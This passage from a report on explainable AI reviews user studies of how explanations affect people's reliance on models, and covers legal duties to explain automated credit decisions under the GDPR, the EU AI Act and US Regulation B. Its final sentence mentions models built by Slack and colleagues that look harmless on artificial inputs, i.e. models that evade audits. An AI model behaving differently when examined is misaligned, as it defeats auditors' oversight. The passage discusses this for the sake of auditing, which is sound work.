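Compared with confidence alone, the nearest neighbours had an effect of roughly 0.5 standard deviations on ImageNet and −0.4 on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest a reason for the difference. When the network mistook a bee-eater for a lorikeet, people could see that the bird lacked the lorikeets' blue and orange pattern. When the network mislabelled a dog, the neighbours often showed an almost identical breed, which seemed to confirm the mistake.

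The heatmap of the main object served as a control, because it came from a separate program that had no access to the network and so could not explain anything the network did. On ImageNet, it did about as well as the two real explanations, and none of the differences between the three heatmaps was significant. If the heatmaps helped people at all, it was probably by drawing attention to the object. Random highlighting had a similar benefit in the hotel-review study that Guo and colleagues reanalysed.

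The results for dogs also depend on how many of the network's mistakes the test included. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included many, so the network was right about only a third of the test images. When they left out the images altered to fool the network and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in the dataset, nearest neighbours came first for dogs too, at 82.9%.

A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model is right in a share r of cases, and an explanation makes people accept its output more often by an amount d, whether or not it is right. People's accuracy then changes by

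rd − (1 − r)d = (2r − 1)d

If d is 10 percentage points, accuracy falls by 3.3 points when the model is right a third of the time, and rises by 8 points when it is right 90% of the time. So if the model is usually right, an explanation can improve decisions without helping people tell right outputs from wrong ones. In this experiment, people who saw explanations tended to accept more labels, except those who saw the heatmap of the main object.

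### When the advice is wrong

Measuring accuracy separately for right and wrong advice is therefore more informative. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) did this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but mostly weren't radiologists. Each assessed 80 X-rays with suggestions from an AI, such as "pneumonia". A quarter of the suggestions came without an explanation, a quarter with a saliency map, a quarter with a short text and a quarter with both. The same network made all the suggestions, and Kayser and colleagues chose the cases so that it was right 70% of the time. The model that wrote the texts had learned from radiologists' reports, so it had the same weakness as other explainers trained to imitate people.

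Accuracy over all the cases did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But people agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time when the explanation was text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanations. If this 3.5-point increase had been the same for right and wrong suggestions, it would have raised accuracy by only 1.4 points (0.4 × 3.5), which would be easy to miss.

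The harm was clearer when the AI was wrong. In those cases, people who saw only text were right less often than people who saw only a map (by 6.2 points) or both (by 7.3 points).

Three radiologists had also rated how accurately each explanation described the X-ray, which is separate from whether it was faithful to the network. A text could describe real signs on the X-ray even when the AI had drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and such texts were especially misleading. People were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a relatively accurate text than when it came with no explanation.

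Explanations helped when correct advice came with an accurate explanation and wrong advice with a poor one. In these cases, text and map together raised accuracy by 6.3 points compared with no explanation. When the quality of the explanation didn't match the advice, people tended to do worse than with no explanation. Doctors can't tell in advance which kind of case they have, but developers could aim for explanations that look bad when the output is wrong. A model trained to sound like a radiologist probably won't provide such explanations.

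Other experiments have found over-reliance. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) summarizes research in which written explanations helped non-experts detect disinformation but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong. Contrastive explanations, which also address the alternative answer, reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice. Asking people to decide before they see the advice can also help. This fits the apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, where visible coefficients no longer did harm when people made their own estimates first.

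Accepting more of a model's recommendations isn't always bad. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues that found under-reliance to be more common than over-reliance. If employees at the bank ignore a loan model that is much better than they are, even an uninformative explanation that persuades them to follow the model could reduce defaults. But they would also follow it more often when it was wrong, and applicants wrongly refused as a result would be worse off.

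### Predicting what the model will do

Haag left out experiments in which people predict the model's outputs, so the small average effect on decisions doesn't show whether explanations help people understand models. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran simulation tests with 32 undergraduates who had studied some computer science or statistics. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from census records whether people earned more than $50,000.

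In the forward test, students studied 16 cases with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and predicted again. In the counterfactual test, they saw a case and the model's output for it, and predicted the output for an altered version of the case, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

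Earlier simulation tests often asked people to predict the output being explained. This is too easy with LIME, for example, because its explanation includes an estimate of the output. Hase and Bansal avoided this, and they also included as many wrong model outputs as right ones, so that nobody could succeed by simply answering the original question correctly.

They compared five kinds of explanation. Anchors are rules under which the model nearly always gives the same output. Decision-boundary explanations change the case step by step until the output flips. The others were LIME, prototypes, and a combination of all four. The table shows how many percentage points each added to the students' accuracy:

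| Explanation | Census records | Film reviews | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | **+11.3** | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchors | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two results in bold are statistically significant, and they are weaker evidence than they seem. The table contains 20 comparisons (the last two columns regroup the same answers), so about one of them would be significant by chance even if no explanation helped. The margins of error are wide, about 8 to 13 points, so several of the other explanations may have helped too. The prototypes came from a separate network built to use them, so their result may not be due to the form of explanation alone.

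One of the film reviews shows how explanations failed. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. Changing "bittersweet" to "teary" and replacing two other words made the output negative. The anchor was the word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the change. LIME gave every word a tiny weight, which suggested that the changes wouldn't matter. After seeing explanations, students gave 13 answers, and only 7 were correct.

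Different forms can also reveal different facts about the same model. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (2022), people had to work out which attributes of simple computer-generated animals affected a network's output. Those who saw generated counterfactual images were right 84.5% of the time, and those who saw ordinary example images, arranged by the network's output, were right 80.8%. The counterfactuals were much better at revealing whether the animal's colour mattered (82.3% against 59.2%), but the ordinary examples were better for the background (95.8% against 79.0%).

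Even people who can predict a model well don't necessarily make better decisions with it, as the apartment experiments showed.

### What people prefer

The clinicians in the X-ray study also ranked the four conditions:

| Explanation | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Time per X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 39% | 42.8 seconds |
| Text and map | 2.05 | 40% | 43.1 seconds |
| None | 2.98 | 14% | 36.0 seconds |
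| Map | 3.11 | 7% | 39.6 seconds |

Clinicians liked text best, although it misled them most when the AI was wrong. They liked maps least, and thought the AI was on average 17% less accurate with maps than with text, although its accuracy was the same by design. A hospital that asked its doctors to choose between maps and text would probably end up with text, the more dangerous of the two. The combination of text and map was popular and did well, so preference wasn't always a bad guide.

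Hase and Bansal's students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed why the system "thought what it did". LIME and the combination of all four methods got the highest ratings, but the combination did not clearly help students predict the model's output. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students predicted better after seeing explanations they had rated highly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Ratings may have been slightly informative about how well students could predict the model, but they found no evidence of this.

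Trust is hard to interpret as a measure of success because an average trust score doesn't show whether the trust was justified. In the review of medical imaging, explanations increased clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of 33 assessments, which is good only if the systems were reliable enough to justify it. The review of AI-assisted decisions in medicine mentions studies in which trust fell after the AI explained incorrect advice, which is what a useful explanation should achieve.

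### Form, task and person

The X-ray study is good evidence that the form of an explanation matters, because the same clinicians saw every form and the same network made all the suggestions. Its result is compatible with Haag's finding that the type of explanation made no significant difference. Haag compared types across experiments with different tasks, and a form that helps with one task and hurts with another will seem to have no effect on average.

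That happened with nearest neighbours in Nguyen and colleagues' study. Haag explains such results with cognitive fit theory, the idea that people do better when information is presented in a way that suits the task. For example, three similar photographs are a good way to check a label only when people can see the relevant difference. The theory needs more direct tests, since many experiments compare explanations without considering how well they fit the task.

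In some tasks, no explanation can help much. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations barely improved their accuracy. The reanalysis showed that this was unsurprising, because the explanations contained almost nothing useful that people's own judgements had missed. Guo and colleagues recommend first testing people without explanations, to find out what useful information their judgements miss.

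There is less evidence on expertise. Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet task with 11 machine-learning researchers. Those shown nearest neighbours were right 76.7% of the time and those shown Grad-CAM heatmaps 68.0%, the same order as for laypeople. But the researchers were experts on the methods, and an expert on dogs might well have benefited from the neighbours that misled everyone else. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people recruited through online crowdwork gained less from AI than others did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate its benefits.

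People with the same job can also respond differently to the same explanations. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, clinicians estimated how far pregnancies had advanced, first with a model's predictions and then with both predictions and explanations. The explanations did not significantly change how much the clinicians relied on the model or how much they said they trusted it. But those who found the explanations helpful became more confident about some estimates and less confident about others, while the other clinicians' confidence hardly changed.

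### How often researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database. Only 253 had titles or abstracts with terms that suggested a test on people. Suh and colleagues read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had run one.

The true share is almost certainly higher, because nobody read the other 18,000 papers. The published search terms include "user evaluation" and "human experiment" but not "user study", so the search would probably miss a paper like *Fool Me Once?*, whose abstract uses that phrase. Suh and colleagues note that even if they had missed nine out of ten such papers, the share would be only 7%.

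Moshkovitz and colleagues' figure of 11% for conference papers is a better estimate for machine-learning research, though only approximate. They did not include conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. Suh and colleagues also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested their methods on users.

Many of the existing tests are weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative, such as an explanation full of grammatical errors. Others skipped testing because they thought their method was obviously clear. *STL* (2023) reports that 25 papers described formal logic as interpretable by humans without checking whether people could interpret it.

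Tests of faithfulness are much more common than tests on people. Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 56% of the papers claimed to include a faithfulness test. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed, 15 had compared explanations with expert knowledge, only four had run a user study, and eight had either not checked faithfulness or assumed it. Comparing explanations with expert knowledge mostly measures plausibility, so it can't replace a test of faithfulness.

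Automatic scores take less work than experiments, but some of the common ones don't predict how much people benefit. Researchers often score a heatmap by how well it overlaps a box someone has drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues compared three scores of this kind with how well people did when they saw the heatmaps. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. By Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, researchers shouldn't use these scores as stand-ins for people on such tasks.

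*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) tells an AI model to act as a participant in a user study and compares its results with those of real people. One of the human results it uses ranks counterfactual explanations above causal ones, and both above no explanation. If models reliably reproduce such results, researchers could discard bad explanations before recruiting anyone. But a model that gets a known ranking right may still be wrong about a new task, because the effect of an explanation can change with the task. Nearest neighbours, for example, helped people with everyday objects but hurt them with dog breeds.

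## What the law asks an explanation to contain

A refused loan applicant can't test the bank's model, but she may have a legal right to an explanation. By Lipton's standard, the explanation must give reasons that can be disproved, and disproving them must be able to change the decision. "You missed a payment in March" meets the first condition because she may have proof that she paid, but "You did not meet our lending criteria" doesn't, because she can't tell what evidence would count against it. Lipton left open how anyone could prove that an explanation was correct "and not merely appeasing".

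### The refused phone contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts important decisions that computers make about people without human involvement. Article 22 lets people contest such decisions, and Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". But the regulation mentions a right to an explanation of the decision only in its preamble, and in 2017 Lipton described the existence of this right as still under debate. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

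An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy enough. When the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the rating, the company replied that this was a trade secret and that it had already told her enough by saying that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the City of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although it had added nothing since. CK went to court again, and the Vienna court asked the CJEU what the company had to tell her.

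The Vienna court also had reason to think the company's explanation was false. The information CK received, including her score, showed very good credit, but the profiling behind the refusal had rated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed to see her data, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list the scores the same rule produced in the six months before and after hers.

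The CJEU held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose is to let them contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't tell from either what to dispute. The company still has to give an explanation when the calculation is complicated.

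The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different, but it left that for the Vienna court to decide. Such an explanation would be close to Wachter and colleagues' counterfactual explanations.

Companies can't refuse to explain just by saying that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data. They have to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The CJEU therefore rejected an Austrian law that generally denied people access when access would compromise a trade secret.

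The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, but the CJEU interprets this broadly. As Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains, the court ruled in 2023 that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the business that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A bank therefore can't avoid the rule by buying its scores from another company. But the GDPR right may not apply if a loan officer really weighs the score against other evidence.

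### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers decisions in which people take part. When an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output, a person affected by it can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on that person, and they must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies to all the high-risk uses listed in an annex to the Act except critical infrastructure. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that evaluating people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, so the loan model would be covered.

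The duty falls on the organisation that uses the system, not on the one that built it. A bank that bought its loan model would itself have to explain the decision, and might need information from the supplier to do so.

The right's start date is less clear. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union amended the Act and postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, which for credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027. The list of postponed provisions doesn't include Article 86. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide by the law firm A&O Shearman, every provision that was neither postponed nor already in force applies from August 2026, so the right formally exists now.

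But Article 86 applies only to systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are among those postponed. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that are already in use when the postponed rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, the applicant can't use Article 86 before December 2027. If the bank introduces its model before then and doesn't significantly change the design, she may never be able to use the article. A court could read these provisions differently.

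### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders must tell refused applicants the specific main reasons for the refusal, or tell them that they can ask for those reasons. This requirement comes from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and it applies whether a person or a computer made the decision. *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from America's Credit Unions, quotes the rule that a lender can't just cite its internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach a qualifying score.

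The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives the official interpretation in *Comment for 1002.9*. The lender's reasons must accurately describe factors that it actually considered or scored, and must include every main reason. The lender has to name a factor even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. But it doesn't have to describe how or why the factor counted against her, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that she hadn't lived at her address long enough. The CFPB thinks that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

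The CFPB applied this duty to machine learning in *Circular 2022-03* (2022). Lenders could not defend themselves by saying that their technology was too complicated to understand. If they relied on post hoc explanations, which approximate the model, they had to be able to validate the approximation's accuracy. The CFPB withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* describes the withdrawals as not necessarily final. The regulation and the official comments still require accurate reasons, but the circular's guidance on approximations is no longer in effect.

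The CFPB has since changed Regulation B itself. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the new rule took effect on 21 July 2026, and none of its three changes concerns the duty to give reasons. One removes the "effects test", under which a lender could break the law with a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group more than others. Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that two organisations challenged the rule in court in October.

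Some states go further than the federal rules. From 1 January 2027, banks in Colorado will have to show customers all the data that an AI system used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026).

### The loan model under each rule

Suppose the bank sends the applicant one of four explanations, with no other information. It could send the formula, a list of reasons ("missed payment, high debt"), two counterfactuals (it would have approved her without the missed payment, or with low debt), or a past applicant with the same problems whom it also refused. The rules seem to lead to roughly these results:

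| Explanation | GDPR | Article 86 | Regulation B | What she could contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | Perhaps, with a key in plain words | No | No | Her data, and how severely the model treats the combination |
| List of reasons | Probably not | Incomplete | Yes | Whether she missed a payment and whether her debt is high |
| Two counterfactuals | Probably | Incomplete | Probably | The same facts, and whether either change would have been enough |
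| Similar past case | No | No | No | Very little |

The CJEU objected to complex formulas, but this one has only four terms, and many people could follow it if the bank explained that A is a missed payment and B is high debt. The weights of a large neural network would clearly fail the court's standard. In the United States, the four-term formula would fail too, because it doesn't single out the main reasons for refusing this applicant.

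A list of reasons could be lawful in the United States but inadequate in Europe, because American lenders don't have to explain how they used a person's data. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), summarises the European duty as telling people which of their data the company used and how it used them. The two counterfactuals partly show how the data were used, because they show that neither problem alone would have led to a refusal.

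Under Article 86, the bank would also have to describe the model's role, which it could do in one more sentence saying, for example, whether a loan officer could overrule the score.

The past case is the weakest explanation, because she can't tell from it which of the shared facts mattered. It also contains someone else's data, so the bank would have to hide that person's identity or ask the authority or a court what it may disclose.

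The list of reasons lets her find factual mistakes. If the missed payment was someone else's, correcting the record would get her the loan. But Lipton's second condition was a way to change the decision. The GDPR gives her the right to have a person intervene and to contest the refusal. Article 86 entitles her only to the explanation, and the American notice rules don't require the bank to reconsider.

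The CFPB accepts several methods for choosing which reasons to give. One compares the applicant's score on each factor with the average for people who only just qualified, and another compares it with the average for all applicants. Both seem designed for models that score each factor separately. The loan model has a joint term, so the bank would first have to divide the 0.4 between the factors, for example with Shapley values.

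The approved applicants closest to refusal are those with only a missed payment, who score 0.3. If the bank compared the applicant with them, it would mention only her debt, which accounts for the whole difference in score. If it compared her with the average applicant, it would mention both problems, since both raise her score. She would have got the loan without the missed payment, which presumably makes it a main reason that the bank can't leave out. If the bank left it out and its record of the payment was wrong, she wouldn't know there was anything to correct.

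### Lawful on paper but unfaithful

If the bank blamed the new account, it would break both European and American law. The GDPR requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", and Regulation B requires factors that the lender actually scored, so both demand faithfulness, at least in part. But a false letter can be short, specific and easy to understand, and these are the only qualities the applicant can judge for herself. CK had grounds for suspicion because the company's information contradicted the refusal, but most people who receive a false explanation won't have such evidence.

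The Vienna court warned that if people couldn't check what companies told them, any company could provide incorrect information, and it asked whether the GDPR guarantees people the means to check. The CJEU pointed out that people have a separate right to make sure their personal data are correct, and it required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had actually arrived at the result. But its answer doesn't give people a right to enough information to verify the explanation.

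The list of scores the expert proposed might have provided that information. If the bank gave the applicant other people's features and scores, she could see that the age of an account made no difference. But with only eight possible kinds of applicant, she could also reconstruct the entire model, which a company with a trade secret fears. A data protection authority is in a better position to check, because it can demand all the information it needs and has a duty of secrecy. It could tell the bank to rerun the model with an old account.

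The bank might also give a false reason without meaning to. Some Shapley values are nonzero for a feature the model ignores if that feature is correlated with one it uses. If the bank's software chose the reasons in its letters from the largest values, a letter might therefore list the new account even though the model ignores it. The bank could discover this with the same simple test, and the withdrawn circular would have given it a clear reason to run one.

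Leaving out a reason is harder to detect than inventing one. If the bank's model penalised foreign-born applicants, a true counterfactual about an applicant's debt would not reveal this. A European court might still accept the counterfactual, since the CJEU considers that such information can be enough, although the bank is also supposed to make clear which data it used. The American comments are stricter because they forbid the lender to omit any main reason. Under either law, the applicant would see only her own case and would have no cause to suspect that a reason was missing.

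The bank or a regulator could find the bias by comparing refusal rates, but American lenders have one less legal reason to look now that the effects test has been removed. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wants a guaranteed explanation for every refusal made with AI and independent audits of lending models. The audits would do more than the explanations to expose a hidden reason. Auditors would have to study decisions about real applicants as well as run the model themselves, because models like those that Slack and colleagues built can look harmless on artificial inputs.
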